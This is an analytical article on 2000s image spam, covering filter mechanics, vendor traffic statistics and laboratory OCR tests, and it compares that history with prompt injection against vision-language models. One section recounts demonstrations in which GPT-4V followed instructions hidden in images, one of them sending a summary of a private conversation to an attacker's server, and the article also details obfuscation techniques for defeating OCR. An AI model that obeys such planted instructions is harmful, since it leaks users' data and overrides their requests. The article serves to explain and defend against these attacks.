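# Image spam and the hiding of instructions in images, audio, documents and encodings

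## How messages are moved out of a text filter's reach

Image spam is unsolicited bulk email whose message is in a picture instead of machine-readable text. It spread in the mid-2000s, when most mail filters judged an email largely by its words, and by 2006 it was a substantial part of all spam. A problem that looks similar now affects language models. Many accept more than one kind of input (text, images, audio, video), and a stranger can plant an instruction in any of them. How much image spam can teach us about this problem depends on what goes wrong in each case.

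### A stock tip drawn as a picture

In the summer of 2006, Tim Peters, a developer of the free mail filter SpamBayes, received an email promoting a stock. The pitch was written in coloured letters inside a GIF image of 429 by 590 pixels, and the only ordinary text was scattered gibberish phrases. In *Spam in Images*, Peters (2006) found that the image used seven colours heavily and some forty others in only one or two pixels each. He guessed that the sender randomised the rare colours so that no two copies of the file would match.

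Two months later another SpamBayes user, Calvin Veltman, complained on the project's mailing list about tips on 19-cent shares. The filter handled Viagra advertisements well, but the stock tips still came through after he had retrained it on hundreds of them. Barrows (2006) replied in *Unwanted stock solicitations* that SpamBayes did not analyze embedded images. The garbage text below the image changed with every message, so each message scored as more legitimate than not.

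Retraining failed because of the way a statistical word filter works. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, gave an influential recipe. The user supplies two piles of mail, one of spam and one of legitimate messages, about 4,000 of each in Graham's case. The program cuts every message into tokens, which are roughly words, and gives each token a probability that an email containing it is spam:

p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G)

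Here b and g are the number of times the token appears in the spam and legitimate piles, and B and G are the number of emails in each pile. The factor of 2 is meant to limit the false positive rate, the share of legitimate emails that a filter wrongly flags. Graham kept p between 0.01 and 0.99. He assigned 0.4 to tokens that were new to the program because he thought unfamiliar words were probably innocent.

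When a new email arrives, the program picks the fifteen tokens whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

P = (p₁ × … × p₁₅) / [(p₁ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p₁₅)]

Graham's filter treats an email as spam if its spam probability is above 0.9. In his mail, the word "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99, and an email with both words and no other evidence would score 0.9997. Words that seldom appeared in spam, such as "though" and "tonight", lowered the probability.

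The same calculation gives the picture email a spam probability of about 0.2%. The program never turns pixels into words, so the pitch yields no tokens. Only gibberish remains, and the result comes from combining fifteen words that the filter has never seen, at 0.4 each. A real message would also offer some evidence that does not depend on reading the message, such as the sender's reputation or oddities in the header (Graham's program did scan headers). But more training on the text changes little, because the filter never counts the pitch, which is the part that repeats from one email to the next.

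Filters built on rules had the same gap. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, adds up the scores of the rules an email triggers and flags the email if the total passes a threshold, 5 by default, as Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007) explain in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*. A rule that looks for words in an email's text cannot detect words in an image. In April 2006 a university mail administrator asked his counterparts elsewhere whether they were seeing stock emails made of images, some with gibberish in front. His own system, Flynn (2006) wrote in *Image SPAM Increase?*, scored them too low to keep them out of ordinary mailboxes. Stock tips suited the method particularly well because they need no link or malicious attachment. The victim buys real shares on a real exchange, as Paul Ducklin of the security firm Sophos pointed out in Computerworld's *Spammers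 lead pump and dump campaign* (2006). Without a link in the email, filters that checked web addresses could not catch it either.

Graham argued that spammers could get round any other barrier but could not hide their content, because "they have to deliver their message", and software that recognised the message would stop them. He also rightly insisted on judging any such plan by how well spammers would do if they knew exactly how the filter worked. Security researchers now call an attack designed for the particular defence under test an adaptive attack. Image spam succeeded as an attack of this kind because the message has to reach a person but does not have to reach the filter as text.

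### What character recognition puts back

The obvious countermeasure is optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts text in images into machine-readable text. In *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006) reasoned that body text and text in images are different "codings" of an email's message. They therefore ran OCR on attached images at the first step, when a filter splits the email into tokens, and passed the result to the same kind of classifier that handles the body.

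Spammers responded with obfuscation, distorting the pictured text so that software misread it but people could still read it. Wang, Josephson and colleagues, in *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection*, trace the technique to the CAPTCHA, the warped-letter puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs. *DeepCapture* (2020) still lists obfuscation as the main weakness of filters that look for keywords in images.

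Spammers can also hide messages from text filters without using pictures, in forms the recipient can still read or hear. The Taipei Times (2006) reported on a Viagra advertisement that spelled the word with several I's and used HTML, the formatting code of web pages and much email, to stack them on top of one another. The screen displayed one I, but the source code did not contain the word. To catch such tricks, *VBSF* (2025) proposes rendering the entire email as an image, as the reader would see it, and running OCR on that. Once filters had begun to cope with pictures, stock spammers tried PDF files, then MP3 audio, and even Word and Excel documents, according to Cawley in *The Evolution Of Spam*, an article on an anti-spam company's blog.

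### How a model takes in a picture, and an order inside it

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. It usually cuts an image into patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers, and generates its reply from a single sequence containing these lists and the words of the conversation. An OCR program passes a string of characters to another program, but a vision-language model can read the text in an image without producing a separate transcript. In *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V*, Willison (2023) gave GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images, a photograph of an enormous pumpkin on a scale. The model described the crowd and the decorations, identified the event as a weigh-off in Half Moon Bay, and read the pumpkin's weight, 2,749 pounds, from the digital display.

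The same ability lets a model follow instructions written in a picture, and Willison's post collects several demonstrations. Meet Patel made a typographic image (a picture of text) with instructions to stop describing the image and say hello. When the user asked for a description, the model replied with hello. Johann Rehberger put a longer text in a cartoon robot's speech bubbles. In response, GPT-4V put a summary of the preceding private conversation into a web address on Rehberger's server, which logged it. Riley Goodside wrote in off-white on white, so that a person looking at his picture saw a blank square. As the hidden text instructed, the model replied that it didn't know what the text said and mentioned a sale at a cosmetics shop.

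These are cases of prompt injection, in which a model treats content from a third party as an instruction when it should treat it as data. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) give a plain-text example in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. A user asks an email assistant to read the latest message, the message tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to the sender, and the assistant does so. They argue that this happens because models often give text from strangers the same priority as text from the application's developer.

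Wallace and colleagues propose an instruction hierarchy, in which the model is trained to rank instructions by their source. The developer's system message outranks the user's messages, and content from tools, such as search results or an inbox, has no authority by default. The model should still follow lower-ranking instructions that are compatible with higher-ranking ones, such as a user's request that a car-sales bot speak Spanish. If the user tells the bot to sell a car for a dollar, the model should ignore the order, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed. When instructions conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one, and they treated every instruction found in web pages and other tool outputs as conflicting. OpenAI's published rules for its models include a similar "chain of command", which OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes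 as a way to settle conflicts between instructions from the company, developers and users.

### Reading failure and authority failure

Changing a message's form can defeat a system in two ways. In a reading failure, the defence never receives the message in a form it can interpret. In an authority failure, the system reads the message correctly but gives it authority it should not have.

Image spam was a reading failure, because SpamBayes never had the text of the stock tip. An authority failure was impossible, since the filter only sorts mail and does not carry out requests in it. Patel's picture caused an authority failure instead, as GPT-4V read the text correctly and better character recognition would have changed nothing.

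One picture can cause both failures in different parts of the same system. Some developers add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens a model's inputs or outputs. If the guard accepts only text, it receives the user's harmless request to describe an image and lets it pass, which is a reading failure. The vision-language model behind it then reads the instruction in the image and follows it, which is an authority failure. Adding OCR in front of the guard may fix the reading failure but not the authority failure, because the main model could already read the image and lacked a sound rule about whose instructions count. Wallace and colleagues taught models such a rule using only text.

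Evasion generally works when the intended recipient can read the message and the defence either cannot read it or does not treat it correctly. Spam was meant for people, so spammers had to distort the image enough to defeat OCR while keeping the name of the share legible to the customer. Biggio and colleagues therefore limited the distortion in their artificial spam images to a level that people could still read. Mail filters could also read a message and still fail to block it. One OCR module for SpamAssassin added 3 points when it recognised a spam keyword, so an email with no other points against it stayed below the threshold of 5.

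A spammer had to keep the text in a picture legible to people, but an injected instruction is meant for a model, and the attacker may want to hide it from people. Goodside had to keep his picture legible to GPT-4V, and he gained by hiding the text from the user, who might otherwise have noticed it. The attacker is now limited by how well the model can read, which makes test results harder to interpret. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack achieves its stated goal. Some also report the modality gap, the measured difference in how often a model follows the same instruction as text and in another form. A low success rate for images can mean that the model read the text and rightly declined to follow it. It can also mean that the model could not read the text, in which case a later model that reads better may follow the instruction.

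Image spam and planted instructions also differ in how many messages the sender needs. Graham put the response rate for spam at 15 per million at best, so spammers had to send in bulk. This made it possible to detect near-duplicates, which are slightly altered copies of images already known. An attacker whose target follows planted instructions one time in ten does not need to send in bulk.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

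A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to get output that the model should refuse. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, also defines it by the aim of getting past a model's safety behaviour. In a prompt injection, the output may be harmless. Saying hello breaks no safety rule, so Patel's demonstration counts as an attack only because a request in the picture overrode the user's.

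People constantly confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complained. His test, quoted in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is whether an application joins untrusted input to a trusted prompt from its developer; if it does not, there is no injection. Under this test, the attacker can be the user. Wallace and colleagues call prompt injection "direct" when the end user supplies the attack and "indirect" when it arrives through a web page or a tool. The definition of prompt injection given above covers only the indirect kind, which resembles spam because a stranger puts a message in a channel meant for someone else's business.

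Forbidden questions drawn as pictures and injected instructions test different parts of a model's training. OpenAI (2025) tells models in its October 2025 Model Spec to obey users and developers except in specific categories that require refusal or a safer answer. A user who draws a forbidden question as a picture already has a user's authority, so ranking sources correctly does not help. The model has to carry over its habit of refusing from text to images. With an injected instruction, it has to carry over the ranking of sources. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, though they are not wholly independent. Wallace and colleagues deliberately left jailbreaks out of their training data, and robustness to jailbreaks still rose by over 30%.

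Pictures also make it harder to tell whose words a model is reading. Rehberger uploaded the robot cartoon himself, as an unsuspecting user who found it online might, so the attacker's text entered the conversation inside the user's own message. A hierarchy that ranks content by the slot it arrives in would give that text the user's rank. Wallace and colleagues also wrote a system prompt, as a baseline for their trained model, that ranks instructions in images and audio below the user's messages and above text from tools, whoever made the picture.

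## What mail traffic showed about image spam

For several years, companies that filter email published counts of image spam. Their figures show how quickly spammers took up a new modality (the form in which content reaches a system) and how soon most of them dropped it. Nearly all of these companies sold filters, and they counted different mail in different ways, so the figures show whether image spam was rising or falling more reliably than they show how much there was.

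### From a curiosity to half of all spam

Image spam existed for years before it became common. The first entry in Graham-Cumming's catalogue of spammers' tricks, in January 2003, was a message consisting of a single picture (*The rise and rise of image-based spam*, 2006). Researchers at Sophos saw Russian examples in September 2004. At first, spammers usually hosted the picture on a website, and the email loaded it from there. When mail programs began to block remote pictures by default, spammers attached the pictures instead.

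The most quoted growth figures come from IronPort Systems, a Californian maker of mail filters. The sources agree that images made up about 1% of spam in 2005, but they differ on the share in summer 2006. Out-Law's *Spam volumes rocket as images bypass filters says security firm* quotes a company statement that put it above 12% in June. Graham-Cumming gives 16% for the same month. *Image spam grows to 20 percent of spam* (2006), a United Press International report from late July, gives 21%. Continued growth may explain the higher figure in the July report, but not the difference between the two June figures.

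IronPort also estimated that spammers were sending 55 billion messages a day, up from 30 billion a year earlier, and that more than five billion of them were pictures. By those estimates, image spam accounted for roughly a fifth of the growth in spam up to mid-2006. Wang and colleagues, writing after the steeper rise later that year, call image spam a major reason for the growth.

By the autumn the estimates were much higher. Sophos found that pictures made up 40% of the spam in its traps on some days. A representative of another large provider said the share was typically 20–40% and peaked at 95% on some days. In *The medium or the message?*, Cosoi (2006) of the Romanian security firm BitDefender put the share at 30–40%, up from about 10% a year before. Wang and colleagues report a rise from 10% to 35% during 2006, but their figures come from other publications and so do not independently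 confirm the vendors' counts.

Image spam peaked that winter. Symantec's *The State of Spam* (2007), an issue of the security company's monthly bulletin, estimated that it made up nearly 52% of all spam in January 2007. X-Force, IBM's security research group, put it at about 50% in the first quarter, as ITBusiness.ca (2008) reported. Symantec's figure fell to 37% in March and 27% in April. *Spam and the Housing Bust* (Prince, 2007) put it at 16% in May and 7% in September. X-Force found almost no image spam by the second quarter of 2008.

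### Three figures for June 2007

The counts were furthest apart during the decline. Symantec's average for June 2007 was 14.5%. IronPort's figure that month was about 20%, down from 33% two months earlier, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Image Attachments for Spam Decline* (2007). BitDefender (2008) reported a fall from 60% in the first half of 2007 to 3% in the first half of 2008. A longer BitDefender report dates the 60% to June 2007, when Symantec's figure was about a quarter as high.

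IBM's published figures are easier to reconcile. Dr. Dobb's reported that X-Force put image spam's share at just over 30% for the first half of 2007, down from more than 40% at the end of 2006. If the 30% figure was an average and the first quarter was near 50%, the second quarter must have been little above 10%. This fits a later IBM article, according to which image spam had almost stopped by the summer of 2007.

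| Period | Symantec | IBM | IronPort | BitDefender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | – | – | about 1% | – |
| June–July 2006 | – | – | 12%, 16% or 21% | – |
| Late 2006 | – | over 40% | – | 30–40% |
| January–March 2007 | 52%, then 37% | about 50% | – | – |
| April 2007 | 27% | – | 33% | – |
| June 2007 | 14.5% | just over 30% (half-year) | about 20% | 60% |
| September 2007 | 7% | – | – | – |
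| April–June 2008 | – | near zero | – | 3% |

Some of the disagreement comes from where each firm looked. Sophos and IBM used spam traps, addresses that exist only to attract spam. So did Cloudmark, another filter company, which said in mid-2006 that half of the spam it caught this way was pictures. A trap receives spam only from spammers who have found it, so customers' mailboxes may get a different mixture. Firms also defined their categories differently. X-Force put "URL spam", emails with little in them besides a link, at 60% and image spam at about 50% in the same quarter, so some messages must have counted as both.

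A few campaigns could also change the figures a lot. Cosoi found that only about one new image appeared per day once BitDefender's software ignored the random noise in spam images. If so few designs accounted for millions of messages, the share of image spam that a firm measured could jump when one large sender changed its method. *Symantec Releases May Spam Report* (2007) warned that Symantec's image-spam figure had "a history of wild fluctuation".

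One count from outside the filter business was far lower. On 21 June 2006, a member of an anti-spam mailing list asked whether others were seeing emails with a picture of the message instead of text. In *Imaged spam*, Hovland (2006) replied that image spam made up 0.6% of the spam his hosting systems rejected, but that he did not know whether this was typical.

Hovland counted only rejected mail, so his count left out any image spam that his filter missed. IronPort claimed that 78% of image spam passed through older filters. If image spam made up 12% of arriving spam, and a filter caught 22% of it and all the other spam, image spam would make up about 3% of what the filter rejected. That is still five times Hovland's figure, so either his filter missed a larger share of image spam than IronPort claimed, or his customers received less of it than IronPort's did.

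IronPort's 78% figure was also an argument for buying a newer filter. Commercial interest could have inflated such figures, but it explains the trend less well, because the same companies that reported the rise later reported the fall. All four firms in the table that published figures for 2007 or later reported a decline. In Symantec's data, growth in other spam doesn't fully explain the decline, because spam stayed at about 65% of email during the spring of 2007 while the image share fell by more than half. None of these counts measures how many people read the messages or bought anything.

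### Better filters

Filter makers credited better filters for the decline. David Mayer, a product manager at IronPort, told Redmond Channel Partner that anti-spam technology was "starting to react" two years after image spam became common. Filters first stored a signature of each known image, and spammers evaded them by varying every copy. Filters then got better at examining the contents of attachments, and some spammers began linking to images on photo-sharing sites instead of attaching them.

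The timing does not fit this account well. In November 2006 Graham-Cumming wrote that current techniques were working against image spam. A month later, in the same journal, Cosoi wrote that many current products were almost ineffective against it. Image spam then continued to grow until January 2007. Both writers could be right if the best filters worked but most organisations had yet to install them. The most direct test would be the proportion of image spam that got through filters each month, but the vendors instead published image spam's share of all spam sent.

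After moving away from images, spammers kept sending stock tips in other forms, which is indirect evidence that filters had made them switch. Kris Lamb, the director of X-Force, told Dr. Dobb's that image spam had fallen because spammers were trying PDF and Excel files, which were better at evading detection.

PDF spam arrived too late to explain most of the fall in image spam. IronPort reported its first PDF attack on 20 June 2007, but by Symantec's count, images had already dropped from 52% of spam in January to 16% in May. Linked images had reached only about 5% of spam in IronPort's count. Symantec's explanation, as Prince reports it, is that text and HTML messages replaced image spam.

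Spammers may have returned to text because it had become easier to get through filters again. X-Force saw stock spam that consisted of little more than the share's symbol, which gives a statistical word filter like Graham's very few words to weigh. David Senf, an analyst at the research firm IDC Canada, thought spammers went back to bare messages because filter makers had tuned their products to catch images and other complex spam. On this view, better filters helped reduce image spam by making pictures less attractive to spammers than short text.

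### Heavier messages

Image spam also took more bandwidth to send. IronPort said an image spam message was more than seven times as large as a text-only one. X-Force found that the average spam message grew from 6 KB to more than 10 KB between 2005 and 2006, then shrank below 4 KB as text and links replaced images.

If bandwidth is the limit, a spammer can send seven text messages for every picture. A picture is worth sending only if it is more than seven times as likely to get past filters and draw a response. If 78% of pictures get through (IronPort's figure) and readers respond equally to both formats, pictures are the better choice as long as filters let through less than about 11% of text spam. If better filters let only 39% of pictures through, that threshold halves to about 5.5%.

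Size therefore matters more as filters improve, but it cannot by itself explain why spammers gave up pictures when they did. Pictures were already large in 2006, when their share was rising fastest. Most spam came from botnets, networks of hijacked computers that gave spammers plenty of bandwidth, as Wang and colleagues noted. Spammers also kept sending large files after they gave up pictures. Google's *1 billion messages not served* (2007) found that that year's PDF, document, spreadsheet and audio attachments significantly affected the overall size of spam.

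The shutdown of McColo, a Californian web host, on 11 November 2008 provided a better test because it abruptly cut spammers' capacity. IBM's *X-Force 2008 Trend & Risk Report* concludes that McColo had been the base for spam-sending computers around the world. Spam in IBM's traps fell to about a quarter of its earlier volume after the shutdown. Within days, spammers switched to more plain text and stopped sending pictures, and from 24 November they made their messages smaller still.

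IBM suggested that spammers were saving bandwidth, but it also thought that elaborate images might have been too much trouble to prepare in the confusion. Image spam returned as capacity recovered. According to IBM (2010), it reached 13% of spam in late April 2009, and in May total spam volume began to rise past its level before the shutdown. Size therefore probably affects what spammers send when bandwidth is scarce, but there is no sign of a comparable shortage in early 2007.

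### The stock-tip trade

The remaining explanation is that the business behind image spam collapsed. IronPort said in July 2006 that most image spam promoted stocks in pump-and-dump schemes, in which the sender buys cheap shares, talks up the price and sells to people who believed the email. On Friday 15 December 2006, shares in Apparel Manufacturing Associates closed at 6 cents, with 3,500 traded. After a weekend of spam, 484,568 shares were traded on Monday and the price passed 19 cents. Two days later it reached 45 cents, and by 27 December it had fallen to 10 cents.

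The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, used this case to justify its "Operation Spamalot". On 8 March 2007 it suspended trading in 35 companies that spam had promoted, for ten business days each. When it announced the operation, the SEC (2007) put stock spam at 100 million messages a week. By October it was claiming success in a second release (SEC, 2007), which quoted a private security report saying that the commission's actions had "triggered" a 30% fall in stock spam. The SEC's chairman, Cox (2007), repeated the figure in November in *Statement on Fiscal 2007 Enforcement Results*.

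Kiplinger's *Stock-Scam Crackdown* attributes the private report to Symantec. Symantec's Doug Bowers gave the underlying percentages to Hartford Business Journal for *SEC makes inroads against financial spam*. Financial spam fell from 30% of all spam in the second half of 2006 to 21% in the first half of 2007, a 30% decline. But the later period includes more than nine weeks before the first suspension, and Symantec's "financial" category also covers loans, credit reports and real estate. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the decline the SEC caused. Bowers told Kiplinger only that it was reasonable to count the SEC among the causes.

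Help Net Security's *SEC's Anti-Spam Initiative causes reduction in financial spam* also relays the commission's report that spam complaints to its online centre had halved. Better filters would have reduced complaints too, since people complain about the spam they see.

Other evidence suggests the effect was modest. Kiplinger found that 38 of the 39 stocks suspended before October were trading again. On 9 August, during a spam campaign for Prime Time Group, the email company Postini recorded more spam than on any other day in the two years it had kept count. Prime Time's shares rose 25% that day to 11 cents, but were at 2 cents two months later.

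Security firms disagreed about whether stock spam was falling. Prince (2007), in *Has Pump-and-Dump Spam Been Dumped?*, reports that the filter company Marshal saw it drop from 50% of spam in February to about 5% in June, while Sophos found that it held steady at 25%. Graham Cluley of Sophos suspected that Marshal had used a smaller sample or was failing to recognise stock tips in new formats. If he was right about the formats, Marshal undercounted stock spam because it could not read some of it. Cluley called the trading suspensions a "minor inconvenience" because the senders had moved on to other stocks, some of them outside the SEC's reach.

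The decline in stock spam was too small to explain the decline in image spam. In BitDefender's figures, stock spam fell from 25% to 2% between the first half of 2007 and the first half of 2008, while image spam fell from 60% to 3%. Even if all the lost stock spam had been image spam, it would account for only 23 of the 57 percentage points. Symantec's data show a similar gap: image spam fell by 45 points between January and September 2007, while financial spam fell by 17 points between late 2006 and the end of September 2007. By then financial spam, at 13%, was more common than image spam, at 7%, which means much of it must have arrived in other forms.

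The figures therefore rule out the stock trade as the sole cause and make size an unlikely one. They cannot show how much each contributed alongside better filters, because a picture's value to the sender depends on its chance of delivery, its cost and the profit from the product. Filters are the most likely main cause, because stock spammers readily moved the same pitch into other formats. The stock trade outlived image spam by many years. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts* (2026) reports suspensions of 14 companies based in Asia over pump-and-dump schemes. Shares in one of them had risen nearly 1,000% in less than three weeks after people promoted it on social media.

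### PDFs, spreadsheets and sound

Spammers tried several other formats in 2007. In May, Symantec found stock spam that used legitimate image-hosting services. This revived the 2003 technique of using remote pictures, but this time filters could not simply block the hosts because people also used them for family photographs.

PDF files followed in June, and Symantec described two kinds. One looked like a professional stock newsletter and had none of the distortion common in spam images. The other was an ordinary stock-spam picture inside a PDF, and it went to more than 30 million people between 17 and 27 June. A filter that examined attached images could miss the same image inside a document.

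PDF spam rose and fell within one summer. It made up between 2% and 8% of spam in July, according to SC Media's *Symantec says spam attachments up, image spam down*, and nearly 20% at its peak. By the end of August it was below 1%. Filter makers may well have adapted faster this time because they had just dealt with image spam. Readers also had to open a PDF themselves, whereas most mail programs displayed an attached picture with the message. The traffic counts do not show how much each of these contributed to the decline.

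Spammers also tested Excel and zip files, and Google saw password-protected emails and an audio file promoting a stock. None of these formats became as common as pictures had been. BitDefender reported that PDF, audio, video and similar formats together made up 10–15% of spam in the first half of 2008. Plain text had by then climbed from 20% to 70%.

Links outlasted the other spam formats. X-Force found that about 90% of spam in the second quarter of 2008 was URL spam. Spammers increasingly linked to well-known sites, which a filter could not block without also blocking legitimate mail. Such sites took 8 of the 60 places in IBM's monthly top-ten lists of spam domains in the first half of 2008, and 19 of 60 in the second half.

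By 2010 those lists included image hosts such as ImageShack, Flickr and Imgur. Spammers probably used at least some of the links to display pictures. If so, counts of attached images overstate how far spammers had given up pictures, because some emails linked to a picture on a website instead of attaching it.

### Returns after 2008

Image spam returned several times, but never for long. Its weekly share in IBM's data reached 13.5% in early October 2008, a few weeks before McColo closed, and 13% in late April 2009. The share briefly reached about 8% at the end of 2011. In December 2013 IBM reported another large wave, from 5 to 16 December and again from the 23rd, this time advertising medical products.

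The 2013 senders took much less trouble than their predecessors. They sent each file unchanged for six days on average instead of varying each copy, so a filter could have blocked it by storing one signature. They also kept each web address for 3.7 days on average, when spammers at the time often changed addresses within hours. They put faint text, much of it from Wikipedia, below the picture to mislead word filters, as the stock spammers had done with gibberish.

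IBM guessed that after an absence of about five years the senders assumed filters were no longer ready for images. Their carelessness fits that guess. The guess explains the 2008 and 2009 returns less well, because they came so soon after the peak that few filter makers can have dropped their image checks. IBM also did not report how many of the 2013 messages got through, so the wave shows that somebody thought images were worth another try but gives little evidence of whether filters had stopped checking them. Across these years, spammers kept the method in reserve and used it when it suited them.

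QR-code phishing uses an image to hide a web address. The sender encodes the address as a square barcode, and the recipient scans it with a phone, which opens a fraudulent page, often a fake login form. A filter that checks only the links in an email's text misses the address, and the phone may lack the protection that an employer has put on its computers. The filter again fails to read the image, but the sender can obfuscate less than the stock spammers could, because the phone's software must still be able to read the code. A mail filter that runs similar software on the image can usually recover the address.

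## Laboratory tests of filters for image spam

From 2005 onwards, researchers tested how well filters could recognise image spam by running them on collections of saved emails and images. Traffic counts do not measure this, although they show that spammers gave up images. Some filters read the text in an image, while others looked for signs of distortion, judged the image's general appearance or compared it with known spam. Spammers kept changing their images, so those in circulation could be harder to detect by the time a filter's results were published.

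### Reading the picture

Fumera and colleagues measured how much OCR adds to a statistical filter. They collected about 21,000 spam emails from their own mailboxes between October 2004 and August 2005, and roughly 4% of these had pictures with text. Another 142,897 spam emails came from SpamArchive, a public collection of donated spam, and about 10% of those had pictures. The legitimate mail came from a public research collection of emails from employees of Enron, an American energy company.

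The researchers sorted the emails by date and split them into consecutive sets, three for their own spam and ten for SpamArchive. Within each set they trained a classifier on the oldest 45%, set its threshold on the next 15% and tested it on the newest 40%. A random split would have put spam in the training data that was newer than some of the test emails, making the results look too good. The classifier, a support vector machine, gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of an email's words and flags the email if the total reaches the threshold.

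The researchers trained the classifier only on subject lines and body text, so words garbled by OCR could not enter the vocabulary. They then classified each test email that contained an image using its ordinary text, its ordinary and OCR text together, and its OCR text alone. The table shows the share of spam emails with images that the classifier missed with a vocabulary of 20,000 words. A limit of 1% means that the researchers set the threshold to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails.

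| Spam collection and false positive limit | Ordinary text | Ordinary and OCR text | OCR text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own mailboxes, 5% | 7.7% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| Own mailboxes, 1% | 36.9% | 25.3% | 19.0% |
| SpamArchive, 5% | 4.7% | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| SpamArchive, 1% | 30.0% | 25.0% | 22.9% |

The 1% limit on false positives is the more realistic one, since a 5% rate would lose one legitimate email in twenty. At the 1% limit, replacing the ordinary text with OCR text roughly halved the amount of spam the filter missed in the researchers' own mail. The improvement on SpamArchive was smaller.

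Even without OCR, the classifier caught about 63% of the picture spam from the researchers' mailboxes at the 1% limit. Many of these emails had recognisable spam text in the body, unlike the stock tips that got past SpamBayes. At the same limit, averaged over several vocabulary sizes, adding the words from the pictures helped the classifier catch another 19.5% of this picture spam but made it miss 3.9% that it would have caught from the ordinary text.

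Fumera and colleagues also typed out the text in their own images by hand, to see what perfect OCR would achieve. With ordinary text included, the misses at the 1% limit fell only from 25.3% to 24.6%. Some of the words that OCR had misread were financial terms, which were also common in Enron's legitimate email, so reading them correctly made the spam look more legitimate. On these images, classifying the words was a bigger obstacle than reading them.

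None of the Enron emails contained an image, so OCR could not cause a false positive in this experiment. The researchers acknowledged this limit, but expected that few legitimate emails would put their whole message in an image. They also reported that spammers were not yet distorting the text in their images, and predicted that spammers would start doing so.

### Speckles and keyword lists

Spammers had begun adapting to filters before the study appeared in December 2006. In August, *Fighting image spam* (Edge, 2006) described two new plug-ins for SpamAssassin and spammers' first responses to them. One plug-in, FuzzyOcr, ran the free OCR program gocr on each image and compared the result with a blacklist of words. It accepted near matches because spammers misspelled words inside pictures too. Spammers soon added a light background of random speckles, which people could ignore but which confused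 gocr. FuzzyOcr's developers then made it remove small specks before reading the text.

The other plug-in, ImageInfo, checked the size of images without reading the text in them. It took the width and height from the header of each GIF or PNG file and added points if one image covered more than 180,000 pixels, or if four or more images did so together. The stock tip that Peters received that summer covered 253,110 pixels and would have triggered the rule, but the same text in an image of 400 by 440 pixels would have passed. Edge thought spammers were already testing their messages on SpamAssassin before sending them, and expected spammers to test against the new plug-in too.

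Readers of the article argued about how to handle OCR's mistakes. One suggested giving gocr's output to a statistical filter, mistakes included, because misreadings such as "INVESToR" would become strong signs of spam. FuzzyOcr's developer replied that the mistakes changed with the font, colour and size of the text, so the filter would mostly learn junk. Misreadings did little harm in the test by Fumera and colleagues, but that does not settle the question, because they used a commercial OCR program on undistorted images and never trained the classifier on its output.

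Edge's article had asked whether OCR could keep up with distortion, and the developer was fairly hopeful. He said that spam images were still advertisements, which lose their appeal as they become harder to read. He conceded that OCR used a lot of computing power. FuzzyOcr reduced the load by storing fingerprints of images it had already recognised, which let it identify up to 40% of image spam without running OCR again.

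### New pictures in 1,779 old emails

Biggio and colleagues tested how much distortion OCR could tolerate, and how much the rest of a filter could compensate when OCR failed. They took 1,779 image spam emails they had received between July 2006 and February 2007 and replaced the pictures with artificial ones. They then ran the emails through SpamAssassin with the simplest of its OCR plug-ins, which added 3 points only when gocr's output contained an exact keyword. The undistorted picture contained keywords such as "stock" and "company", and the plug-in recognised it every time.

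The researchers imitated three kinds of obfuscation that they had seen in real spam:

- **Random colours.** Each pixel of the text has a random colour, and the background consists of thin horizontal stripes in other random colours.
- **Shifted letters.** Each letter moves up or down by a random amount, over a background of random coloured shapes.
- **Cut letters.** Lines in the background colour cross the text and break the letters into pieces.

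The researchers measured distortion on a common scale. For each setting that affected how many words OCR misread, they chose a lowest value l and a highest value u at which people could still read the text. A degree of obfuscation d corresponded to the value l + d(u − l), so 60% was six-tenths of the way from l to u. They used a logarithmic scale for cut letters. With ten degrees for each kind of obfuscation, the experiment needed 53,370 distorted images.

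Random colours defeated the plug-in even at low degrees. Cut letters had an abrupt effect once the degree passed 80%. At 100%, the plug-in recognised none of the images with random colours or cut letters, but it still recognised about 66% of those with shifted letters. People could read all of the images, so spammers could defeat this OCR program while keeping their text legible.

SpamAssassin still caught between 75% and 90% of the emails at full obfuscation when it also used its statistical text classifier and network rules. The emails differed only in their images, so the highest rates were probably for shifted letters, which the plug-in could often read. When the plug-in failed completely, the rate was probably closer to 75%.

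### When three points matter

Suppose an email gets 1.3 points for an odd header and 2.0 because the sending machine is on a blacklist (these scores are invented for illustration). If OCR finds a keyword in the picture and adds 3 points, the total is 6.3, above SpamAssassin's threshold of 5, and the filter flags the email. If the spammer distorts the picture enough that OCR misses the keyword, the total stays at 3.3 and the email gets through.

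If the text classifier finds the body suspicious and adds 2.4 points, the email has 5.7 points without OCR, so distorting the picture doesn't help the spammer. If the email has only the 1.3 points for its header, OCR raises the score to 4.3, and the email gets through even though the plug-in recognised it. The plug-in can therefore change the outcome only if the other rules give more than 2 points and no more than 5.

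Biggio and colleagues measured how often this happened with real spam images. They restored the original pictures and added 253 emails with more than one picture each. The table shows the share of these emails that SpamAssassin caught, with and without the plug-in.

| Other parts of the filter in use | Without OCR | With OCR |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rules only | 31.6% | 41.3% |
| Basic and network rules | 46.2% | 51.4% |
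| Basic rules and text classifier | 70.3% | 78.4% |
| All of them | 80.8% | 86.8% |

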